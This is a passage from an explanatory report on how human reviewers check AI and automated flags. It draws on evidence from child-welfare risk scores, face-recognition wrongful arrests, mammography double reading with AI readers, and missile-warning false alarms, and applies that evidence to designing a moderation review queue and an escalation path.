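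Horowitz and Kahn explain the curve by the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of beginners to overrate what they know. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, Koch (2026) considers that idea too simple for people working with AI. Koch cites an experiment with 249 people in which those who overrated their own competence relied on the AI too little. Overconfidence about AI and overconfidence about oneself could therefore have opposite effects on how much a reviewer relies on the AI.

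*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used the same aircraft task with people who had more training. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
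| Same, counting only rounds where the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting the AI's right advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the other group to make an error by following the AI. The 9.0 and 3.9 percent figures understate how often each group followed the AI when it was wrong, because they appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right.

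The last row of the table probably isn't evidence of widespread algorithm aversion. It covers about as many rounds as there were easier rounds with AI advice in total, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. If so, someone who was right, saw the AI agree and kept their answer would count as having rejected good advice.

The cadets scored much higher than the public on knowledge of AI, but this may not be why their results differed. Within the two groups, neither AI background nor skill in the practice rounds predicted who followed wrong advice. The cadets also differed from the public in nationality, sex and military training. They took the survey in 2025, while the public took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

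Cadets switched 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. The matched members of the public barely distinguished between the two. The cadets used technical context about how reliable a particular source was, which is what a flag reviewer needs to do.

Both studies measured what people knew about AI in general. A reviewer could understand how neural networks learn and still not know that this classifier flags song lyrics. Neither study tested whether a list of one system's typical mistakes helps people catch them.

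### Facts about the case

The best evidence on case context comes from a computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-abuse hotline workers decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that uses public records about the family to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. The program labels the highest-risk calls "mandatory", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated.

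The program sometimes read zeros where the records had real entries, so workers saw wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and checked whether workers had followed the wrong ones.

Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, hotline workers investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have had a higher score and about 30 percent of the rest. When social workers visited the families, they opened a case for more than half of the underestimated calls and 15 percent of the others. The hotline workers had evidently noticed real problems that the score didn't reflect.

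Workers also caught some scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all the calls labelled mandatory, but 57 percent of those labelled mandatory by mistake, so they overrode 43 percent of the mistaken labels.

Below the highest scores, though, workers corrected overestimates much less clearly than underestimates. This matters for flag review because an overestimate is the closest equivalent here to a false flag. A worker can learn from one alarming detail in a call that a low score is wrong, but it is harder to be sure that a high score is wrong, because the reason for it may be in a record the worker hasn't opened. The comparison also doesn't separate small errors from large ones, so the overestimates may have been smaller.

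The workers apparently didn't know about the fault, so technical context can't explain their success. De-Arteaga and colleagues talked to county staff and suggest several other reasons. The workers had heard the call, which the program had not used. They could open the original records, where the entries the program had misread were still correct. They had also learned the job before the score existed, so they knew how to read those records themselves, and they had the authority to disagree with the score.

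The study couldn't vary any of these conditions, so it can't show which mattered most. It also measured errors against the program's corrected score, which may itself be wrong about a family. Still, unlike those in the study, reviewers in many queues have nothing comparable to the phone call or the records, and those who have never worked without a classifier may not know what to look for even in a full history.

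Giving reviewers more facts can also give them more grounds for prejudice. The evidence from child welfare is mixed. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research in which Allegheny's workers reduced the racial bias in the program's predictions by overriding its errors. But in a field experiment, *Better Together?* (2025), showing workers the score narrowed the racial gap in investigations of low-risk children. De-Arteaga and colleagues found little change in either direction. A platform can reduce the risk of prejudice by showing reviewers the conversation and the account's history without the user's name or photograph.

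### When nobody looks for the facts

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied the photographs to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them as possible child abuse. Google closed his account and reported him. The police obtained a warrant, searched everything in the account and concluded that he had committed no crime.

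Kashmir Hill reported the case in *The New York Times* in August 2022. Google told her that human reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs. It had also consulted paediatricians so that its reviewers would recognise medical conditions, but a medical photograph and an abusive one can look alike. The difference in this case was the nurse's request, which the photographs didn't show.

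The father explained all this in his appeal, but Google refused to restore his account, even after the police had cleared him. It cited another item in the account, a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Context that arrives after the verdict is of little use unless someone reconsiders the verdict. Hill also found a father in Texas who had lost his account in almost the same way, which suggests a recurring type of error that Google could have taught its reviewers to expect.

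Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit shows how a second person can seem to confirm a match without adding any facts. In January 2020 the police arrested him for the 2018 theft of watches from a shop. Face recognition software had matched a blurred image from the shop's camera to an old driving licence photograph of Williams. A detective then put that photograph in a set of six and showed it to a security contractor, who picked Williams even though she had seen the theft only on the recording.

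The software had searched for faces that looked like the thief's, so a person comparing the photographs with the same recording unsurprisingly chose the same face. Her choice therefore provided little independent evidence, even though it seemed to. Williams had been driving home from work at the time of the theft and had posted a video from his car, but nobody had asked about his whereabouts before arresting him.

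Williams sued, and in June 2024 Detroit agreed to new rules as part of a settlement:

- Police may not arrest anyone solely because of a face recognition result, or because of a photo lineup that directly follows one.
- They may not hold such a lineup at all unless independent and reliable evidence already links the person to the crime.
- The department must train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
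- It must audit every case since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

The limits on arrests and lineups force detectives to look for case context. The training is meant to supply technical context.

Similar cases have continued elsewhere. In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, for bank thefts in North Dakota, about 1,200 miles away. According to her lawsuit, as described in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, a Fargo detective sought the warrant based on a face recognition match, with no other evidence that she had ever been to the state. She spent nearly six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges.

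Police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match but declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which relays a Fox News report of the lawsuit. If that is accurate, both departments had the same output, but only West Fargo's insisted on more evidence. Fargo's police and city government acknowledged investigative errors in March 2026.

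In another case, a Florida officer suspected Robert Dillon of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's more than 300 miles from his home. According to Dillon's complaint, quoted in Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, the suspect was supposedly a regular customer. That alone should have made the officer doubt the facial recognition match.

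Case context can also fail when the reviewer doesn't know how reliable the software is. In 2023 a Reno casino's software matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned, reportedly with "100 percent certainty". Killinger was carrying a driving licence with his photograph and a different name. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer arrested him anyway and suspected that he had conspired with someone at the licensing department. The officer treated the match as more reliable than the licence.

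At least 16 people in the United States are known to have been wrongfully arrested after face recognition matches. Nobody knows how many false matches officers correctly rejected, so the number can't be turned into an error rate. But written rules alone do not appear to be enough. A detective in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024. According to his lawsuit, police policy there already treated matches only as leads. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss the case in November 2026.

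### Training reviewers

Training for the platform's reviewers could begin with the classifier's known errors. The trainer would collect past false flags, sort them by cause and show several of each kind, such as lyrics, film quotations and boasts before a match. The trainer should also show true flags that looked harmless at first, or reviewers will learn only to dismiss flags.

The support for this part is indirect. The cadets used what they learned about an adviser's testing. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, wrong advice did a lot of harm on X-rays where the problem lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. Doctors are known to miss things in these places, so it seems worth warning people about such places. Horowitz and Kahn's curve is a reason to teach reviewers about this classifier's mistakes rather than about AI in general. But if training can't prevent automation bias, as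 Parasuraman and Manzey concluded, a list of error types may help reviewers recognise those errors while leaving them just as likely to defer to the classifier on unfamiliar ones.

Practice with feedback has better support. In Li and Steyvers's study, people judging coloured dots learned within 50 rounds to discount an overconfident AI. White and colleagues cite two studies in which feedback improved face matching, but note that some recommended training methods don't work. Koch describes an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence an AI expressed, even after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

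The practice cases must include wrong flags, because a trainee who sees only correct ones will learn to rely on the classifier. According to a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues quote, people made more automation bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

On the platform, the harder problem is finding enough true flags. Only 90 of the 5,090 flags are true, so a trainee working through the ordinary queue would need to review about 1,130 to see 20 true ones, which would take 94 hours at five minutes each. The trainer therefore has to assemble a set with many more true cases, perhaps half, and give the correct answer after each verdict. Because an even mix can make people readier to see threats, the last part of the training should use a realistic mix, and the trainer should tell trainees about the change. None of the studies followed trainees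 into a real queue, so it is unclear how long the benefit would last.

Reviewers also need the option to answer "can't tell". The passport staff didn't have it and had to answer within 18 seconds. West Fargo's police in effect gave this answer when they declined to act on the match to Lipps. No good experiment has tested how the option affects flag review, so the case for it rests mainly on logic and arithmetic.

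The platform's reviewer confirms 81 true flags and 250 false ones. Suppose the reviewer could answer "can't tell" and did so for 9 of the true flags and 125 of the false ones. The confirmed flags would then include 72 true and 125 false ones, raising the share that are true from 24.5 to 36.5 percent. Of the 134 uncertain flags, 6.7 percent would be true. That is far too low to justify calling the police about a typical one, but well above the 0.5 percent at which another review is worthwhile.

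The gain depends on reviewers being unsure about false flags more often than true ones. If they were equally unsure about both, the share of true cases among the confirmed flags would stay the same. Reviewers might also never use the option because their manager counts it as unfinished work, or they could use it to avoid hard decisions. Asking them to name the missing fact would discourage that avoidance. It would also give the next person a question they can look up in a minute, such as "Is there a match on Friday?", rather than a note like "seems ambiguous" that they can't act on.

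## Adding a second reader and settling disagreements

Some organisations have a second person read every case, including the ones the first reviewer found easy. Breast screening programmes in Europe have done this for decades. They provide the best measurements of what a second reader adds, because biopsies and later diagnoses show which readings were right.

In *double reading*, two trained readers examine the same mammogram and each decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The reading is *blinded* if the second reader doesn't know the first reader's decision. When the readers disagree, some programmes recall the woman. Others use *arbitration*, in which a third reader or a *consensus meeting* of several readers decides.

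### What the second reader finds

Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied 99,013 screening examinations in the south of the Netherlands. Thirteen radiologists did the blinded double readings. There was no arbitration, so either reader could recall a patient alone.

| | First reader | Added by second reader | Both |
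|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2,928 | 612 | 3,540 |
| Cancers found | 616 | 82 | 698 |
| False alarms | 2,312 | 530 | 2,842 |
| Share of recalls with cancer | 21.0% | 13.4% | 19.7% |

The second reader raised the number of cancers found by 13 percent and the number of false alarms by 23 percent. Coolen and colleagues think the second reading is worthwhile. But 59 percent of the extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade, compared with 40 percent of those the first reader found, and some of these might never have caused harm. They also point out that the first readers knew somebody else would look, and might have read differently otherwise. A flag reviewer who expects a colleague to catch mistakes could similarly become less careful.

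Arbitration removes many of the false alarms. Christine Robinson and Norlinda Johnston, in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024), audited two years of consensus meetings at a screening unit in Northern Ireland. Of the 815 women readers had disagreed about, 312 were recalled, and 40 had cancer.

The other 503 women avoided further tests, but some of them may have had cancer too. Robinson and Johnston report that the unit's rate of *interval cancers*, which appear between screenings, stayed within national standards. That is somewhat reassuring, but a few cancers missed at these meetings would hardly change the whole unit's rate.

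Two readers can also agree and be wrong. Morrell and colleagues, in the same collection, describe a unit in Gateshead that began sending mammograms to a third reader even when both readers wanted a recall. Recalls fell from 7.1 to 4.6 percent of women at their first screening and from 3.0 to 2.1 percent at later ones, and the unit didn't find fewer cancers. National targets for recall rates dropped at the same time, so the third reader may not explain the whole decrease.

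### Hiding the first verdict

A second reader who can see the first verdict may simply adopt it. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, looked for this effect in the records of 1.1 million women in England, where some centres hid the first reader's decision and others didn't. When the first reader had asked for a recall, the second reader disagreed 38.6 percent of the time if blinded and 33.0 percent if not. When the first reader had cleared the woman, blinding made almost no difference.

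So the influence ran mostly towards recall, which is the direction that matters for false flags. English centres arbitrate when the two readers disagree, so a case usually misses arbitration if the second reader copies the first reader's recall. The woman then goes for tests on what is in effect one person's judgement.

Of the women recalled after blinded reading, 22.1 percent had cancer, compared with 20.6 percent after unblinded reading. Both methods caught about the same share of cancers. But this wasn't an experiment, and the centres that used blinding may have differed in other ways. First readers also recalled slightly fewer women when the second reader was blinded, even though first readers had no earlier verdict to copy.

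Blinding has a different effect if one reader's vote is enough for a recall. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study with that rule in which blinded reading caught 83 percent of cancers, compared with 76 percent for unblinded reading, but produced more false alarms. An independent second reader adds recalls under that rule but can prevent them under the English one.

Second readers seem to be more influenced by the first reader's opinion when that reader is more senior. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 Scottish examinations in which the second reader did not see the first opinion unless they chose to look. Second readers agreed more with colleagues who had more experience than they did, and less with colleagues who had less, but there was no record of who had looked. The study found no effect on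 the number of cancers detected, although it had only 11 readers and many of the pairs had read too few cases for a precise estimate.

They suggest that new readers could learn by reading second with the first opinion visible. That may be good training, but it shouldn't count as an independent check. A platform that pairs a junior reviewer with a senior one should at least have the junior record a verdict before seeing the senior's.

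### AI as an additional reader

An AI system can be a third reader that never sees the human readers' verdicts. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added an AI reader to the double reading of mammograms from 15,356 women in Germany. The two radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the AI's results. Every mammogram that either radiologist or the AI flagged then went to a consensus meeting, where the AI's results were available.

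The two radiologists found 105 cancers, and the AI's flags led to ten more. To find those ten, reviewers at the meeting discussed 2,264 women instead of 1,403 and recalled 149 more women. Nine of the ten were invasive cancers of a relatively slow-growing type. The AI missed 13 cancers that the radiologists caught, including four that were triple-negative, an aggressive type. So the AI was useful as an addition to the radiologists, but a programme that relied on it alone would have missed some aggressive cancers.

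*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes the use of an AI in Hungary to recheck women whom double reading had cleared. A human arbitrator reviewed each case it flagged. During routine use with 15,953 women, the arbitrators reviewed 1,186 flags, recalled 48 women and found 11 cancers. Several of the researchers worked for the company that makes the AI.

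Ng and colleagues also calculated that, with a higher threshold, the arbitrators would have reviewed only 457 flags and still found ten of the 11 cancers. The other 729 reviews therefore found one cancer, a much lower rate than the overall 11 cancers from 1,186 flags.

### When the AI and the radiologists disagree

An AI's flag is useful only if the people who settle disagreements take it seriously. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and an AI read each mammogram, and a flag from any of them sent it to a consensus discussion. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues compared what happened to the flags from each source among 54,991 women.

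| Who flagged the mammogram | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 1.0 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 0.5 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 1.4 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 9.7 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 28.3 |

Reviewers in the discussions recalled women three times as often after a flag from one radiologist as after a flag from the AI alone, even though the AI's flags led to the detection of twice as many cancers. Of the women recalled after an AI-only flag, 22 percent had cancer, compared with 3.4 percent after a flag from a single radiologist.

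The 22 percent figure can't show whether the radiologists wrongly dismissed many of the AI's flags. If radiologists recall only the most suspicious 5 percent of a group, a high share of the women they recall will have cancer, whether or not any of the others do. To judge the dismissals, we need to know how many of the 1,800 women dismissed after an AI-only flag had cancer. The researchers planned to check this by counting later interval cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*.

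The figures are better evidence that people gave radiologists' flags too much weight in the discussions. When both radiologists flagged a mammogram and the AI didn't, the discussions led to 360 women being recalled and nine cancers being found. A radiologist may be able to defend a suspicion in a way an AI can't, or people may find it awkward to overrule a colleague. A platform could avoid some of this by hiding the source of each flag until the people settling the disagreement have given their own view.

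*Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* tested letting an AI cancel recalls after the humans had decided, using past examinations that had led to a recall. The AI would have prevented 30 percent of the false alarms, but the share of cancers caught would have dropped from 96.7 to 91.1 percent.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI, another Swedish trial, used AI scores to set how many radiologists read each mammogram. It randomly assigned about 105,900 women to either standard double reading or screening with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, as Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* describes. The radiologists could also see the spots the AI had marked as suspicious.

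Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in January 2026.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

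The AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

Lund University describes the first row as 12 percent fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93. That difference could easily be due to chance, since the data are consistent with anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. But the trial did achieve its main aim, which was to rule out a rise of 20 percent or more. The increase in cancers caught at screening is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). This is strong evidence that a screening programme can cut its reading work a lot without missing more cancers.

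MASAI compared two whole workflows, however, and didn't test whether radiologists resist wrong AI output by deliberately giving them wrong marks. The 82 cancers would include any that a radiologist overlooked because of a low score, along with those too small for anyone to see at the time. The benefits evidently made up for any such harm, but the results are compatible with the British experiment in which readers caught fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed. They also can't show how much of the benefit came from sorting the mammograms and how much from marking them.

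In a more cautious design, a second radiologist reads each case unless the first radiologist and the AI both find nothing. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) describes a study that combined this with extra human review of women flagged by the AI but cleared by double reading. The combination found about 10 percent more cancers, although the researchers only simulated removing the second radiologist.

### More readers for the platform's queue

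The platform's reviewer confirms 81 of the 90 true flags (90 percent) and 250 of the 5,000 false ones (5 percent). Suppose the platform hires more reviewers with the same skill, and that their errors are independent, meaning one reviewer's mistake on a flag doesn't make another's more likely. If two reviewers must both confirm a flag, they will confirm 0.90 × 0.90, or 81 percent, of the true flags and 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent, of the false ones.

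If a third reviewer settles disagreements, a flag can also get through when only one of the first two confirmed it:

- true flags: 0.81 + (2 × 0.90 × 0.10) × 0.90 = 97.2 percent
- false flags: 0.0025 + (2 × 0.05 × 0.95) × 0.05 = 0.725 percent

| Rule for confirming a flag | True flags | False flags | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 81 | 250 | 24.5% |
| Either of two | 89 | 487.5 | 15.5% |
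| Both of two | 73 | 12.5 | 85% |
| Two, and a third if they disagree | 87.5 | 36 | 71% |

The Dutch rule, under which either reader's vote is enough, would push a typical confirmed flag below the platform's 20 percent threshold for a police referral. The rule suits a screening programme better because the next step there is usually another scan. Requiring both reviewers to agree nearly eliminates false confirmations but loses eight true cases that a single reviewer would have forwarded. Adding a third reviewer looks like the best option.

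It is also much more work, because two people have to read all 5,090 flags and a third has to read the roughly 490 on which they disagree. At five minutes a flag, that adds 465 hours to the 424 the queue already takes. Most of the added hours go to flags that the first reviewer rejected and that score too low to justify a second review.

A less time-consuming option is to give the second reviewer only the 331 flags that the first confirmed, and to call in a third reviewer when the second disagrees. That takes about 48 extra hours. About 80 true flags and 24 false ones would still be confirmed, so 77 percent of confirmed flags would be true. The platform would keep nearly all the true cases that a single reviewer finds and remove nine in ten of the false confirmations.

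A second reviewer who received only confirmed flags would know the first reviewer's decision on each one, so the second review would no longer be blinded. The platform can fix this by mixing in rejected flags, about 430 of which already deserve another look because they scored 0.95 or above. The second reviewer would then read about 760 flags without knowing which ones the first reviewer had confirmed.

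### Errors that readers share

All these figures depend on the reviewers' errors being independent, which is unlikely when everyone reads the same messages. Suppose every reviewer wrongly upholds 150 of the false flags because none of them has the fact that would clear them up. For example, someone might write "Friday is going to be a massacre" about a chess tournament that the conversation never mentions.

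Each reviewer still confirms 250 false flags, these 150 and another 100 from the remaining 4,850, so no reviewer looks worse individually. But when two reviewers must agree, they confirm all 150 and about two of the others. That leaves about 152 false flags instead of 12.5, and the share of confirmed flags that are true is 32 percent instead of 85 percent.

Adding more reviewers of the same kind hardly helps. A third reviewer to settle disagreements raises the share to 36 percent. If ten reviewers all had to agree, they would still confirm all 150, but only about 31 of the 90 true cases.

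A second reviewer would agree with only 26 percent of the first one's confirmations if their errors were independent, but with 68 percent given the shared errors. A supervisor who treats agreement as a sign of quality would therefore prefer the team with shared errors, although it sends many more harmless people to the decision authority.

The figure of 150 is invented, but shared errors also occur in screening. In the Dutch study, first readers found 616 of the 866 cancers that were eventually detected, or 71 percent. If the second readers' misses had been independent of the first readers', the second readers should have found about 71 percent of the remaining 250. They found 82, or 33 percent. Some of the 250 were probably not visible yet, which is another reason both readers can miss the same cancer.

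False alarms also overlap. The ScreenTrustCAD counts imply that an average radiologist flagged about 4 percent of the women in whom nobody found cancer. A second radiologist flagged 44 percent of the women whom the first had wrongly flagged, compared with the 4 percent or so expected if their false alarms were independent. The AI flagged 29 percent of the same women, compared with 5 percent of all women without a cancer diagnosis.

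These figures treat every dismissed flag as false, though some will have been correct. Still, the AI repeated a radiologist's false alarms less often than another radiologist did, even though it raised slightly more false alarms in total. That helps explain why a flag from the AI and one radiologist led to a cancer diagnosis about seven times as often as a flag from two radiologists. An AI trained on many thousands of other mammograms seems to make mistakes on somewhat different images than a radiologist does.

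### Giving the second reader something new

The platform's own classifier can't serve as the independent second reader, because it selected the flags in the queue using the same text the reviewers see. A second reviewer can make different errors if they have different information, such as the account's earlier history or knowledge of a group's slang. Suppose the platform gives its second reviewer facts that clear up 100 of the 150 deceptive flags. If both reviewers must agree to confirm a flag, about 54 false flags are confirmed, and 57 percent of the confirmed flags are true. That is a much bigger improvement than the platform got from adding a third reviewer who knew no more than the others.

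A second reader therefore helps most when they have facts the first reader lacked and don't know the first reader's verdict. These conditions can conflict, because the extra facts often come from a file that also contains the verdict. One solution is to have somebody else look up the missing fact and add it to the conversation and the account's history, which the second reader then reviews without seeing the verdict.

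Extra facts also change how the platform should settle disagreements. Suppose the second reviewer knows about the chess tournament and rejects the flag. If the third reviewer sees only the conversation, they'll make the same mistake as the first and confirm the flag by two votes to one. Majority voting would undo the benefit of the extra facts on nearly all of those 100 flags. Whoever settles the disagreement needs to see what the second reviewer saw, and should ask why the two reviewers differed before deciding who was right.

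## Building an escalation path that works under pressure

The reviewer who read "None of you will be laughing after Friday" answered "can't tell", gave an estimate of 15 percent and recommended finding out more. Unless someone has already decided who will find out and by when, that recommendation may still be sitting in the file on Friday. An escalation path settles both in advance, because there may be no time to do so once a threat arrives.

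### The parts of a path

An escalation path starts with written triggers that describe which cases to escalate. "Escalate serious threats" is a poor trigger because two reviewers will interpret it differently. "Escalate if the writer names a target and a time" leaves less room for interpretation.

Each level should add information, expertise or authority that the level below lacks. Someone who looks up whether there is a match on Friday adds information, a psychologist who has studied threats adds expertise, and a manager who can call the police adds authority. A team leader who only rereads the same conversation adds none of these and will tend to repeat the reviewer's mistakes.

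Every level also needs a time limit and a default for when nobody answers. If a file waits for a manager who is on holiday, the default is to do nothing, even though nobody chose that. When the deadline passes, the power to refer a case to the police should pass to a named deputy if the case is above the platform's 20 percent threshold for referral. Cases below the threshold can stay open for the next shift. Anyone should be able to take steps that are easy to undo, such as saving the messages before the user deletes them.

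A reviewer who believes a closed case is dangerous needs a way to raise it with someone other than the person who closed it. Otherwise they can only drop the matter or go around the system. Raising it should reopen the review without triggering any other action.

Finally, when someone cancels an alert, everyone who received it has to confirm that they know it is over, because some may not read the cancellation.

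### Missile warnings in 1979 and 1980

The American system for detecting a nuclear attack is one of the few escalation paths with published counts for each level. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine, and radars tracked the missile. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado analysed the data and sent its results to the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers. The satellites and some of the radars also sent their data directly to all four command posts.

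When a signal looked doubtful, the posts held a conference. US senators Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences held from January 1979 to June 1980 in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980).

| Conference | Who took part | Number held |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the four posts | 3,850, including 147 about a possible threat |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
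| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | 0 |

The duty officers considered a possible threat about twice a week, and none was an attack. Two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real objects. In October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launched from a submarine. In March 1980 the Soviet Union test-fired four missiles, and the possible paths of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon (Odom, 1980, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*). The other two conferences followed faults in NORAD's computers.

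On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack because data from a test scenario had entered the live system. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, relayed Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account of the response. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. The conference judged the warning false in under six minutes. By then or soon after, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard.

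Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, since nobody could explain how the test data had reached the live display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that tests had not reproduced the fault and left open whether a person or a computer had caused it. Brown's six minutes are also open to question. According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with his account.

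A faulty chip caused the alarms of June 1980. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some zeros to twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its officers couldn't see what NORAD was sending.

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two incoming missiles. The count soon jumped to 200, Brown told President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). SAC phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but SAC's crews started their engines anyway because bombers on the ground would have had only minutes to escape. Later the Pentagon's screen showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed.

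Officers at all the posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the sensors showed nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of an attack, and the numbers differed from post to post.

The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, which Hart and Goldwater describe as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also set off preparations for war. The Pacific Command's airborne command post got ready to fly, and it took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no attack.

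NORAD installed software to catch another false alarm, but it failed to stop one on 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists this as a fifth threat assessment conference. A White House memo dated 6 June, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), says the alarm stayed below that level, as do Brown and the senators.

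NORAD then changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack warning, and gave its officers a display of what they were sending. According to *3/6 June False Indications*, a military talking paper (Budura, 1980), SAC's officers also got new orders to wait for NORAD to express confidence in a warning, or for direct sensor data, before preparing their aircraft.

In all three computer alarms, the duty officers already had the useful check, which didn't depend on the part that had failed. The senior people who joined the conferences added authority, but the duty officers could see without their help that the sensors were blank. On the platform, facts that can clear a flag therefore belong with the first reviewer rather than with a specialist two levels up.

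The alarms don't prove that the path was safe. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officers might have been jumpier during a political crisis, or if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same time. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with a burst of bad data. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one.

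### What Stanislav Petrov did

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet satellite warning centre near Moscow when its computer reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later blamed the false reports on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

That much is well documented. A retired Soviet general, Yury Votintsev, described the incident in the 1990s, and Petrov gave his own account to David Hoffman of *The Washington Post* in 1999. Petrov said he doubted an attack would begin with only five missiles and distrusted a system the military had rushed into service. He had to report before ground radars could have detected anything, and he put his chance of being right at about even.

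Petrov's job was to report a warning to people who could have waited for the radars, and Soviet leaders would have made any decision to retaliate. He had no missiles to launch, so he could not have refused to launch a counterattack, as the popular version says he did. The claim that he prevented a nuclear war is a guess, because nobody has published records showing what they would have done if he had called the attack real. It isn't an absurd guess, since relations between the two countries were very bad that month.

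The American officers could immediately compare the warning with other sensors. Petrov couldn't do this in time, so he relied on his knowledge of how the system was built and what a real attack would look like. No procedure required this. Another officer with the same screens might have passed on the warning as genuine, and Petrov's doubt would have been disastrous if the missiles had been real. An organisation can't count on having someone like Petrov on duty, but it can teach reviewers how the classifier fails and give them a form with space to explain why they doubt a flag.

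Petrov also said that his superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log during the alarm. A reviewer who expects a similar reprimand has good reason to forward the next flag without comment.

### The cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, a camera system called Omnilert flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old at Kenwood High School in Maryland, as possibly holding a gun. He was holding a bag of crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline:

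- 7:04 p.m.: The system sends an alert for review.
- 7:05 to 7:06: Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it.
- 7:17: The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct.
- 7:23: The first police officer arrives.

Allen told WMAR-2 News that officers pointed guns at him and handcuffed him (*State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*). Human reviewers had reached the right answer within two minutes, and one of them worked with the police.

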